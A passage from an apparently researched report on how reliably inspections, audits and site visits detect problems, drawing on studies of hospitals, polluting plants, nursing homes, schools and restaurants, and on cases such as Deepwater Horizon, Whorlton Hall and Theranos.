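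Barnett and colleagues suggest that staff were more vigilant because inspectors were watching. The number of admissions and the length of stay did not change noticeably that week, and the researchers adjusted for recorded illnesses, so it is less likely that hospitals were treating healthier patients. Chance is harder to rule out for the teaching hospitals, because their confidence interval comes close to zero.

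The vigilance explanation is also incomplete. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, written for Harvard Medical School, reports that the effect did not seem connected with the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) adds that pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests were no rarer during surveys, though preventable complications after surgery fell slightly. Extra care might be expected to reduce all of these. Vineet Arora, a doctor quoted in The Rheumatologist, asks whether the cause was a concerted effort to follow safe practices or "something else going on".

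Jena called a survey "an enormous fire drill" for the hospital. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths a year if they were always as vigilant as they are during a survey. The estimate assumes that staff could sustain that vigilance all year.

### Whether the two hospital studies conflict

The Danish and American results may be compatible, because the researchers compared different things. Ehlers and colleagues varied whether Danish hospitals were warned of an inspection and found similar ratings, while Barnett and colleagues found differences between weeks with and without surveyors in American hospitals. Every Danish hospital had surveyors in the building when it was rated. If staff take more care because someone is watching, they would have done so in both Danish groups, and the ratings would have been similar.

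A surprise visit removes the time to prepare but not the effect of being watched. Everybody knows the inspector is there by the middle of the first morning, so an inspector who stays a week may see five days of unusually careful work.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. A doctor who thinks harder about a diagnosis may save a patient without changing any of the 113 Danish indicators. The American effect was about 2.5% of the death rate before adjustment, which is too small to detect in a study of 23 hospitals.

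Restaurants provide stronger evidence that advance warning affects inspection results. Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied health inspections in Las Vegas, where inspectors sometimes visit several establishments in succession. The first has no warning, but word can reach the others before the inspector does. When an establishment was visited first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and cited it for 31% more critical violations than on other occasions.

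Surprise inspections are probably most useful when the staff have something to lose and can hide the problem quickly. A cook can throw out old food and wash a counter in a few minutes, so even a brief warning helps a kitchen. Rewriting a hospital's procedures or retraining its nurses takes longer.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some assessors find a problem and leave it out of their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a system set up by the High Court in 1996 required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were that an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

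Plants still chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new set of rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

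Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not where. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

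Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their measurements. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously similar, with 73% of them between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

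The table combines all the pollutants. The first three rows follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. The miss rate in the last row is the share of readings falsely reported as compliant divided by the share that were really over the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
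| False reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Implied miss rate for readings | 65% | 14% |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The true miss rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because any false alarms by the auditors would cancel out some of their misses. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors passed about two out of three illegal readings.

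Part of the gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its pollution controls properly for the day and switched them off before the surprise check. But advance notice would not easily explain why so many figures sat just under the limit. The gap also nearly disappeared under the new rules, even though auditors still made appointments.

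Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take a bribe, and back-checks alone would still let plants shop for a lenient auditor. Pay for accuracy probably had an effect of its own, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it was introduced at the start of the second year, although that comparison was not randomized.

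Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, apparently because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

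The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But the same conflict of interest exists wherever an organization picks and pays its own assessor, including when an AI company pays for an outside evaluation. The remedy is harder to apply to safety culture. Back-checks worked because a second team could measure pollution again ten days later. No similar measurement can check an assessor's judgment that a safety culture is "strong", and nobody can pay assessors for accuracy without a way to measure it.

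### The inspector's day

Independent inspectors with no reason to lie are still inconsistent over the course of a day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied food safety inspections by local health departments. They found that inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit could keep them past their usual finishing time. Together, these effects would mean about 14% fewer citations at a fourth inspection that risked running late than at a first inspection that didn't. The researchers checked whether citations fell because inspectors saved the cleaner premises for later in the day, and concluded that this was not the reason.

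Each additional violation at one establishment also raised the number of violations that the inspector cited at the next one by 1.51%, even though the two were unrelated. Inspectors became stricter after visiting a place that had deteriorated since its last inspection, but not more lenient after visiting one that had improved.

These figures come from an early draft. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, reports the same pattern, and its online supplement describes a sample of 12,017 inspections that lasted about an hour on average. Ibanez and Toffel estimate there that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers eliminated the effects of the daily schedule and doubled those of the previous stop. That estimate assumes that the additional citations would be correct, but the data show only that strictness varies, not which level is right. An inspector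 who has just left a filthy kitchen may be too harsh on the next one.

A visiting team could still act on the finding about fatigue, without extra resources, by using the first morning to see the part of the site that worries it most. On a three-day visit with interviews from breakfast to dinner, the last interviewee is likely to get fewer follow-up questions than the first.

Familiarity has a larger effect than fatigue. In Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* (2014), which uses Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors. Jin and Lee concluded that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things, and that inspectors pay more attention on their first visit. They also tested whether inspectors had grown too close to the owners and rejected that explanation. The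 finding is a point in favor of short visits by strangers, and it implies that an assessor who returns every year should expect to find less each time, even if the site has not improved.

### Why culture is harder to test

These experiments measured pollution, deaths, penalty points and compliance with written standards, but not the shared assumptions that make up a safety culture. The closest measure is how much behavior changes when an inspector is present. By that measure, Barnett and colleagues may have detected something about the culture of American hospitals in general, since patients were slightly more likely to die in weeks without an inspection.

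An accreditor could not use the same method to tell whether a particular hospital relaxes when the surveyors leave. The survey weeks in the data contain an average of 123 Medicare admissions per hospital, and about nine of those patients would normally die. Chance alone could easily make that six or twelve, which would hide any effect of the inspectors.

Comparing two kinds of inspection also reveals only the problems that one kind finds and the other misses. If surveyors on both announced and unannounced visits overlook a hazard that the staff regard as normal, the comparison will not show it. Only the Gujarat experiment checked the assessors' reports against an independent measurement, so it is the only one that allows a miss rate to be calculated.

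Rare problems are also hard to study. If one hospital in 20 were seriously dysfunctional, a trial with 23 hospitals would include about one of them, and the average score could hardly show whether surveyors had spotted the problem. A direct test would send several teams to the same organizations, including some with a serious problem the researchers already knew about, and vary the notice, the length of stay and the choice of interviewees. But researchers who knew of a serious hazard could not ethically leave it in place to see whether the inspectors noticed.

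## Whether inspectors agree with each other and with later events

The American government comes close to directly testing whether nursing home inspectors agree with each other. State inspectors visit every home that takes money from Medicare or from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. A few weeks later, federal inspectors inspect some of the same homes.

### Inspecting the same nursing home twice

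The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wants the second visit to take place 10 to 30 working days after the first. The federal team should be about as large as the state team, and its sample should include at least half of the residents the state team sampled. It completes its own inspection before comparing results. For each problem that only the federal team cited, it decides whether the state inspectors had enough evidence to cite the problem too. This step excludes, for example, a problem with a resident who moved in after the first visit.

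The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, analyzed 976 of these repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), state inspectors had missed at least one serious deficiency in 142 of them, or about 15%. "Serious" means that residents had been harmed or were at risk of death or serious injury. In about 70% of the inspections, the state inspectors had missed at least one lesser deficiency that could have caused more than minimal harm. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) added another year of data and found almost the same rate of missed serious deficiencies, 161 of 1,139 inspections, or 14%.

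The inspectors most often missed failures of basic care, such as not preventing pressure sores or not giving residents enough to eat and drink. Some of the problems they missed were obvious from the files. At one home, federal inspectors found that staff had systematically failed to carry out monthly drug reviews since June 2006, which the state team had not cited at any level.

The 15% is a share of all 976 homes, many of which had no serious problem to miss, so it is not a miss rate. State inspectors cited about one home in five for a serious deficiency in 2007. If their misses were spread evenly between cited and uncited homes, 20% of homes would have a serious citation and another 12% (15% of the remaining 80%) would have a serious problem but no serious citation. That gives a rough miss rate of 12 out of 32, or about 38%. The rate would be 43% if all the misses were at uncited homes,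 and much lower if most were at homes the state had already cited for another serious problem. CMS does not choose the homes at random, and some of its regional offices pick those with many pressure sores, so the homes in the sample may be worse than average.

Federal inspectors can also miss problems. If they find only 70% of the serious problems that the state team overlooked, the true share of inspections with a serious miss is about 21%. GAO counted problems that the state inspectors missed, but not those that only the state inspectors found. Both teams also work to the same federal standards, so neither is likely to cite a danger that the standards leave out.

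Other errors would make the state inspectors look worse than they were. A home can deteriorate in six weeks. The federal inspectors are also judging their own disagreement with the state inspectors, and they already know the problem is there. An inspector who has just found a neglected pressure sore, for example, may be too quick to conclude that anyone would have seen it.

GAO found that in nine states, at least a quarter of repeat inspections revealed a serious problem the first inspection had missed, while in seven states none did. Some of this variation is luck, because many states had very few repeat inspections. A state with an average miss rate and 12 repeat inspections would have a 14% chance of having no serious misses.

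CMS also sends federal inspectors to accompany state teams and grade their work. In 4,023 of these joint visits, the federal inspectors rated only 7.7% of teams below satisfactory at investigating and 9.2% at deciding what to cite. In South Dakota they rated no team below satisfactory on either skill, yet 4 of the state's 12 repeat inspections found a serious problem that state inspectors had missed. GAO warns that state inspectors may be more attentive when federal colleagues are watching, as hospital staff seem to be during accreditation visits. Repeating an inspection is therefore a better test of inspectors than accompanying them.

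Inspectors can also find a problem but understate its severity. In 2003, GAO reviewed 76 state inspections of homes with a history of harming residents. In 39% of them, inspectors documented problems they should have classified as actual harm but put in a lower category. Anyone relying on an inspection should read the detailed findings as well as the grade.

More recent figures are less informative. In CMS's *Fiscal Year 2022 (FY22) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Findings* (2023), 16 of the 28 states with enough data met the standard for identifying and grading serious deficiencies, but the report scores each state rather than counting the deficiencies that inspectors missed. CMS did not score the measure for 2023, and its *Fiscal Year 2024 (FY24) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Findings* (2025) does not include it. The repeat inspections continue, but *A Closer Look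 at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that CMS expected to do fewer checks on state inspectors in fiscal 2026 because of the previous year's government shutdown. KFF also found that inspectors were more likely to cite serious deficiencies at homes with low staffing. That is some evidence that the citations reflect real conditions, although inspectors may look harder at those homes.

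### Hospital inspectors in England

Two teams that inspect the same site can disagree because they saw different things or because they judged the same things differently. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) tested whether inspectors judge the same things differently. They studied the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, while it was replacing a detailed checklist with expert judgment. Its teams include the commission's permanent staff, doctors, nurses, managers and patient advocates. They rate services as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate on safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership.

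Boyd and colleagues sent ten vignettes, each a short extract from an earlier inspection report, to people who had recently taken part in inspections. The inspectors had to choose a domain and a rating for each vignette, and 286 people completed all ten. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Individual inspectors agreed fairly well on ratings (alpha of about 0.79) but much less on domains (about 0.34). Agreement on ratings varied widely between vignettes. For one, 93% of inspectors chose "good", while for another 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". A hospital with many borderline services could therefore get quite different ratings depending on who inspected it. The inspectors' professions and experience explained little of the disagreement.

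Leadership is the domain closest to safety culture, and inspectors had the most trouble with it. Some could not separate it from the other domains, or did not know whether to assess the managers of the ward or those of the whole hospital. A medical director who served on one of the teams called it the hardest domain to rate, because there was very little quantitative data and the judgment rested largely on "what one hears".

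One team argued over a department with three "never events" in six months, which are serious, preventable mistakes such as operating on the wrong part of the body. One inspector asked how anyone could call the department good. Another replied that the precautions it had introduced since then were the best he had ever seen. Both knew the same facts, but more time on site would not have settled the argument because they disagreed about whether a safety rating should describe a department's record or its response to that record.

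Boyd and colleagues also used the survey answers to simulate teams that decided by majority vote. Teams of five were more consistent than individuals, with an alpha of 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for domains. Voting tends to cancel out individual inspectors' quirks, but it worsens errors that most of them share. The table shows the chance that a team of five reports a serious problem, assuming that the inspectors notice it independently.

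| Who decides | Each inspector has a 70% chance of noticing | Each inspector has a 30% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 70% | 30% |
| Majority of five | 84% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 83% |

A majority vote helps inspectors catch an obvious problem, but it raises the miss rate for a subtle one from 70% to 84%. Two teams that vote this way would agree with each other about the subtle problem 73% of the time, compared with 58% for two individuals, because both teams would usually miss it. Voting is a sensible way to settle a borderline grade but a poor way to decide whether a hazard exists. If one inspector out of five believes that an alarm is disconnected, the team should check it.

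Real teams discuss their evidence as well as vote. Boyd and colleagues watched inspections in which the team met twice a day to do this, and interviewees described colleagues challenging each other productively. But inspectors mostly gathered the evidence alone or in pairs, so the rest of the team often had to rely on one person's account. The vignettes came from finished reports, in which someone had already decided what mattered and put it into words. Inspectors who have to find the evidence themselves would probably agree less than those given vignettes.

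### Two inspectors at the same school

England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, tested agreement on real visits. It had introduced one-day inspections for schools it already rated good. The inspector either confirms that the school is still good or converts the visit into a full inspection within 48 hours to look into a possible decline or improvement. For Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), two inspectors visited the same primary school on the same day, gathered evidence separately and submitted their decisions before discussing them.

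In Ofsted's study, the two inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 cases. If they had decided at random, choosing each option as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 45% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.85 on a scale similar to the one Boyd and colleagues used. But with so few schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. Ofsted had hoped to include about 80 schools, but some head teachers opted out and regional offices often had no second inspector to send.

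The inspectors may also not have been fully independent of each other. They worked in the same school on the same day, and observers checked on them at only four of the schools. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* reports that in an earlier pilot at seven schools, two pairs discussed their findings and each submitted a joint decision. Ofsted excluded one inspection from the main study because the lead inspector had influenced the other inspector. It also found minor breaches of the rules in other inspections, but thought they had made little difference.

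The inspectors also recorded their views during the day. By mid-morning, when they had usually met the school's leaders and seen little else, they differed at five of the 20 schools where both had recorded a view. By the end of the day, they differed at only two of 24. Ofsted attributes the early differences to how inspectors interpreted that first meeting, and the later agreement to the evidence they collected afterward. Assessors who mainly talk to managers may therefore agree with each other less often than those who see the work.

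At one of the two schools where the final decisions differed, one inspector thought the school might be outstanding, while the other was not convinced it was still good. A full inspection then rated it good.

Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the inspectors were right. At eight schools, both inspectors thought they needed more evidence that the school was still good. Full inspections found that six had declined and two had not, which is a respectable result for a one-day visit meant to decide where to look harder. At 13 other schools, both inspectors agreed that all was well, so Ofsted did no full inspection. If some of those schools had been failing, the study would still have counted them as cases of agreement. It therefore provides some evidence about false alarms but can't show how often inspectors missed a failing school.

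An inspectorate could easily get its inspectors to agree more often by asking simpler questions. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) points out that two teams would be more likely to reach the same result with a standard list of yes-or-no questions, but that most people would not consider that a good way to judge education.

Detailed checklists do not always produce agreement, however. Boyd and colleagues cite research in which nursing home inspectors agreed well in Australia and poorly in the United States, where inspectors have about 200 standards to check. Boyd and colleagues suggest that a few broad standards may work better than many detailed ones, because inspectors can keep them all in mind and discuss whether they have enough evidence for each.

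### Accreditation and patients' outcomes

Another test of an inspection is whether it predicts what happens later. Lam and colleagues (2018) compared older patients at about 4,400 American hospitals. Private bodies such as the Joint Commission had accredited roughly three quarters of them, and state inspectors reviewed the rest. As Crist reported for Reuters Health, patients at the accredited hospitals were no less likely to die and only slightly less likely to need readmission.

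That result is weaker evidence against site visits than it may seem. The unaccredited hospitals had inspections too, so the study compared two kinds of visit. Most hospitals in both groups had also passed their inspections, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well either kind of visit identifies the worst hospitals. A more recent study, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV. Only one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure, differed significantly. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 tests.

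Supporters of accreditation cite a larger body of research. In a column published by the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) disputes Lam and colleagues' approach and argues that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He counts 170 articles with a statistical analysis, 135 of which favored accreditation or certification. Counting articles gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, identified 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five found no benefit, and none found that accreditation did harm overall.

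Some studies in that review tested prediction more directly by comparing hospitals that met most of the accreditors' standards with hospitals that met few. In several of them, patients at the high-scoring hospitals were less likely to die, though other studies found no such relationship. The detailed score may therefore contain information that a pass alone does not. Good managers may produce both tidy records and healthier patients, and accreditation itself may not prevent any deaths, but a patient choosing a hospital could still use the score.

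The content of inspectors' findings may help explain why the relationship is not stronger. *A retrospective review of how nonconformities are expressed and finalized* (Hovlid, Høifødt and colleagues, 2015) examined 36 Norwegian health inspections that had found violations. None of the formal findings concerned what had happened to patients. Most were that the organization lacked a management system to ensure that some process met the requirements, and the inspectors often cited missing guidelines, training or incident reports. In some cases they did not explain how the defect would affect anyone's care.

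### Culture scores and later harm

Most research on whether safety culture predicts accidents uses questionnaires, because a researcher can send the same one to many workplaces. This research tests site visits only indirectly. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared a staff survey at American nuclear power plants with measures of plant performance, and found that plants with better survey scores tended to do better on some of those measures. But when both are measured at about the same time, good performance may make staff happier and so raise their survey scores.

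The same difficulty affects studies of safety climate and injuries. Beus and colleagues (2010) combined the results of many such studies and found that past injuries predicted an organization's climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have seen a colleague hurt will naturally say that their employer neglects safety, so their answers reflect past injuries accurately but are less useful for predicting later ones.

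Farup (2015), in *Are measurements of patient safety culture and adverse events valid and reliable?*, adds that many of the studies that support these questionnaires asked the same employees about both culture and safety, and a cheerful employee may rate both highly. Two medical departments in a Norwegian hospital trust had scored differently on a culture survey. To measure safety separately, Farup had a trained team search their patients' records from the same period for signs of harm.

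The department with the better culture score had more adverse events. Its staff gave an average score of 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.62 in the other department. They also rated their patients' safety higher and reported fewer incidents. But the team found adverse events in 28 of the department's 137 patient records (20%), compared with 10 of 135 (7%) in the other.

The staff with the high scores may not have recognized their own mistakes, or they may have recorded them more carefully, like the staff of the open hospital departments that Westrum cites. The second explanation fits the details better, because the whole difference came from the mildest kind of event, temporary harm that needed treatment. More serious harm was about equally common, with seven cases in the higher-scoring department and five in the other.

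The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 58% of the staff in the low-scoring department answered the survey, and they may have been the more critical ones. The departments also treated different patients, since 73% of those in the low-scoring department had cancer, compared with 13% in the other. Searching records is an unreliable method too, and Farup cites research in which two teams both identified only 31% of adverse events. Two departments are too few to show that good culture scores generally go with more harm, but they do show that a department with a better score can have more harm. Farup reasonably concludes that nobody should use a culture score as a substitute for measuring harm.

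### Before and after a blowout

The Norwegian safety researcher Stian Antonsen had a rare chance to compare what people thought of an organization before and after a near-disaster on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform that the Norwegian company Statoil operated in the North Sea. In November 2004, gas escaped during work on a well and came up through the seabed under the platform. Most people on board left by helicopter. Those who stayed stopped the flow by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well. The gas did not catch fire and nobody died, but an explosion could have destroyed the platform.

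The company had surveyed the platform's safety culture before the blowout, and the results were favorable. But the investigation afterward found that people had not followed procedures or assessed the risks properly, that they had worked without the required barriers against a blowout, and that managers had been too little involved. Antonsen concluded that the survey had been of little use for predicting a major accident.

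Several things could explain the contrast. A questionnaire mostly records what Schein called espoused values, and the crew may have sincerely believed they put safety first. They may also have come to see their shortcuts as normal. An average score can hide a serious weakness in one activity, such as planning work on wells, if the rest of the platform is properly run. Answers about helmets and slippery decks may also be weak evidence of the risk of a blowout.

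But the investigation may have been at fault as well as the survey. People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an unfamiliar historical episode, and those told the outcome considered it more likely than those who weren't told. Investigators who arrive after a blowout know that something went badly wrong, and they keep looking until they can explain it. If they had examined a platform without an accident just as thoroughly, they might have found ignored procedures and distracted managers there too.

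This makes it hard to know what a damning investigation proves. Suppose investigators would report a poor safety culture after 90% of accidents, but also at 60% of similar platforms without one. The finding would then be only 1.5 times as likely after an accident as without one. It would be weak evidence both that culture was to blame and that the earlier survey was wrong.

Hindsight affects findings that rest on opinion more than findings of fact. Knowing about a blowout is bound to influence a judgment that managers were "too little involved", but an inspector could have checked the day before the blowout whether the well had the barriers that the rules required. The missing drug reviews at the American nursing home were also a matter of fact.

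Snorre A is also a single case, noticed because of the blowout. Even a survey that was usually right would sometimes give a good score to a platform that later had an accident. A researcher would need scores from many platforms, including those where nothing went wrong, to tell how often that happens. A fairer test of the investigators would be to show them files from platforms with and without accidents, with everything that revealed the outcome removed, and ask them which platforms had a bad safety culture.

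## Case reports of visits that missed the problem and visits that found it

Snorre A is one of several sites that had an assessment not long before a disaster or a scandal. To compare these cases, we can ask who visited each site and for how long, what they saw, what they concluded, and what was really wrong. Visitors missed the problem on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, at the English hospital Whorlton Hall, in a clothing factory in Karachi and at the blood-testing company Theranos. They found it at BP's Texas City refinery, at 14 English hospital trusts and at Boeing.

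### A safety award on the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Four senior managers from BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board at the time. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, recounts in *Management Walks Arounds* (2011) that they had flown in by helicopter about seven hours earlier for a "management visibility tour".

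The managers were touring the rig while the crew was losing control of the well. For hours there had been signs that the well was "flowing", meaning that the barriers had failed and oil and gas were rising from several kilometers below the sea floor. Neither the crew nor the visitors recognized the danger in time.

The visitors had come to congratulate the crew. According to UNC's Kenan-Flagler Business School, they presented a special safety award about two hours before the explosions. The companies must have decided on the award before the visit, so it reflects their view of the crew's past record and is little evidence of what the four managers learned that day.

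Hopkins blames the way such visitors think about safety. In the journal version of his paper, *Management walk-arounds*, he argues that they too often look for "slips, trips and falls" and overlook the hazards that could blow up the rig. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns injuries such as falls, from process safety, which means keeping oil, gas and other dangerous materials under control. A crew can go years without a broken finger and still be close to a blowout. Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety*, a page about a training film, goes further and claims that people in the Gulf had no concept of process safety.

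The managers might have learned more from a few questions about the well than from a tour of the decks. In *The failure of monitoring prior to blowout* (2011), Hopkins explains that fluid constantly circulates into and out of a well during drilling. The two flows normally balance, and an imbalance can be an early sign of a blowout. The managers could have asked how much fluid was going in, how much was coming out, and who was comparing the two. Hopkins concludes that neither company was serious about making this warning system work, so the answers might have been revealing on an ordinary day too. However, the managers were on a goodwill visit to their own crew and had just presented a prize, which made it difficult to start questioning the crew closely.

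### A hundred visits to Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a private hospital with 17 beds for autistic people and people with learning disabilities. The National Health Service paid for their care. In 2019, the BBC program *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of support workers taunting, intimidating and restraining patients. The hospital closed. According to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Four support workers found guilty of ill-treating people with learning disabilities*, prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine members of staff, four of whom were convicted.

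Official agencies visited the hospital at least 100 times in the year before the abuse came to light, according to an article archived on News Sniffer. The Care Quality Commission had rated the hospital "good" in 2016.

An earlier commission team had been more critical. Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, who inspected the hospital in 2015, wrote a critical report that the commission did not publish at the time. According to the BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse*, people at the commission considered it "not of publishable quality" and thought some of its findings lacked evidence. Stanley-Wilkinson later resigned and called the decision a missed opportunity to prevent the abuse. The commission asked an outsider, David Noble, to look into the matter, and announced his conclusion that it should have published the report.

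The commission's chief executive accepted this, but said in a statement carried by Brentwood Live that the 2015 inspectors had found concerns about how the hospital operated and no evidence of abuse. The 2019 film cannot show how staff behaved three or four years earlier, so the "good" rating may have been less wrong than it looks. The visitors of the final year are harder to excuse. What happened to the 2015 report also shows that an inspectorate can lose a warning after its inspector has left the site. An editor who insists on firm evidence for every criticism will prevent some false alarms, but will also tend to cut the first signs of a bad culture, because they seldom amount to firm evidence.

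The commission also asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, whether it could have recognized the abuse sooner. She found several reasons why its inspectors had not (CQC, 2020). According to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's summary of her review, inspectors might have detected the abuse by interviewing patients and their families in depth, using closed-circuit television, or talking to short-term staff who had since left. HSJ's *Unannounced CQC visits may have exposed Whorlton Hall quicker* reports that she also thought more unannounced visits could have helped.

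Talking to former temporary staff is a particularly good idea that inspectors could copy almost anywhere. These people have worked inside the organization, no longer depend on it, and may not have stayed long enough to consider its habits normal. Surprise visits are less promising against this kind of abuse, because a support worker can stop taunting a patient as soon as a stranger walks in. The undercover camera worked because the staff did not know anyone was inspecting them.

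### A certificate for a factory in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers (early counts put the toll at nearly 300). Many died behind locked exit doors. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, the nonprofit that sets the standard, gives the certificate's date as August 20 in its *Q & A* (2012).

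Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that two inspectors visited in August and approved the factory in nine areas, including health and safety, child labor and minimum wages. It also reports that the nonprofit got much of its money from corporations. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, identifies the auditing firm as a subcontractor of RINA. It quotes Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, as saying that the fire extinguishers were there only on days when auditors came.

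RINA maintains that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit, which it says was about two months before the fire. It points to photographs from after the fire that show substantially different conditions. RINA and Ahmed could both be right. If managers put up extinguishers and unlocked the doors for the day of the audit, the auditors saw a factory that complied, and the certificate was accurate for that day. But survivors also described barred windows, which would have been harder to hide from the auditors than locked doors.

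The dispute went on for years, and in 2018 survivors and labor groups complained to the Italian office that handles grievances under the international guidelines for multinational companies. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* reports that after months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits. The refusal doesn't show who was right about the factory.

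Like RINA, an independent firm sent by the German retailer KiK gave the factory a clean audit. KiK bought clothes from the factory and had sent the firm there four times, most recently in December 2011. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* reproduces a statement in which KiK explains that the audits continued until "no fire safety findings were left". The earlier audits had therefore found fire hazards. Either the factory fixed them and later let safety lapse, or its managers had learned what auditors wanted to see.

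A second clean audit is reassuring only if it could have caught what the first one missed. If two audits each had a 40% chance of missing a fire hazard, and their errors were independent, both would miss it 16% of the time. But if managers put up the same extinguishers before each audit, whatever fooled the first auditor would probably fool the second, and both would miss the hazard close to 40% of the time.

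### The laboratory that Theranos did not show

Theranos, a company that investors valued at $9 billion, claimed it could run medical tests on a few drops of blood. In December 2013, inspectors from CMS, which oversees clinical laboratories, visited its laboratory in Newark, California. They cited several problems but did not see the technology that had made the company famous.

The Verge (2015), drawing partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the inspectors toured a section full of instruments that Theranos had bought from other manufacturers. The company's own analyzer, the Edison, was elsewhere. Employees in a section called "Normandy" had orders not to enter or leave during the visit. The inspection documents do not mention the company's own technology, and a CMS spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the agency had not inspected it.

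The inspectors' findings about the ordinary instruments may have been accurate, but they, or anyone reassured by the inspection, mistook part of the laboratory for the whole. A visitor who had read any of the company's publicity could have asked to see an Edison running, and a refusal would have been informative.

The first federal officials to examine Theranos's own technology came from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They arrived without notice in August 2015 and finished in mid-September. According to Fortune (2015), they found that the company kept poor records, mishandled complaints, and had not tested the design of one device under real or simulated conditions of use. They also noted that it had no documented schedule for internal quality audits until after their inspection began. Inspectors do well to ask when each document was written, because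 a company can quickly produce a missing document but cannot easily fake evidence that it existed earlier.

CMS inspected the laboratory again that autumn, after a former employee had complained. Fortune (2016) relayed reports that the violations were more serious than those of 2013. In January 2016, the agency told Theranos that its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy and, Fortune (2016) reported, gave it ten days to show that it had removed the danger. The laboratory may have deteriorated since 2013, so some of the problems the second team found may not have existed at the first inspection.

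### The warning at Texas City

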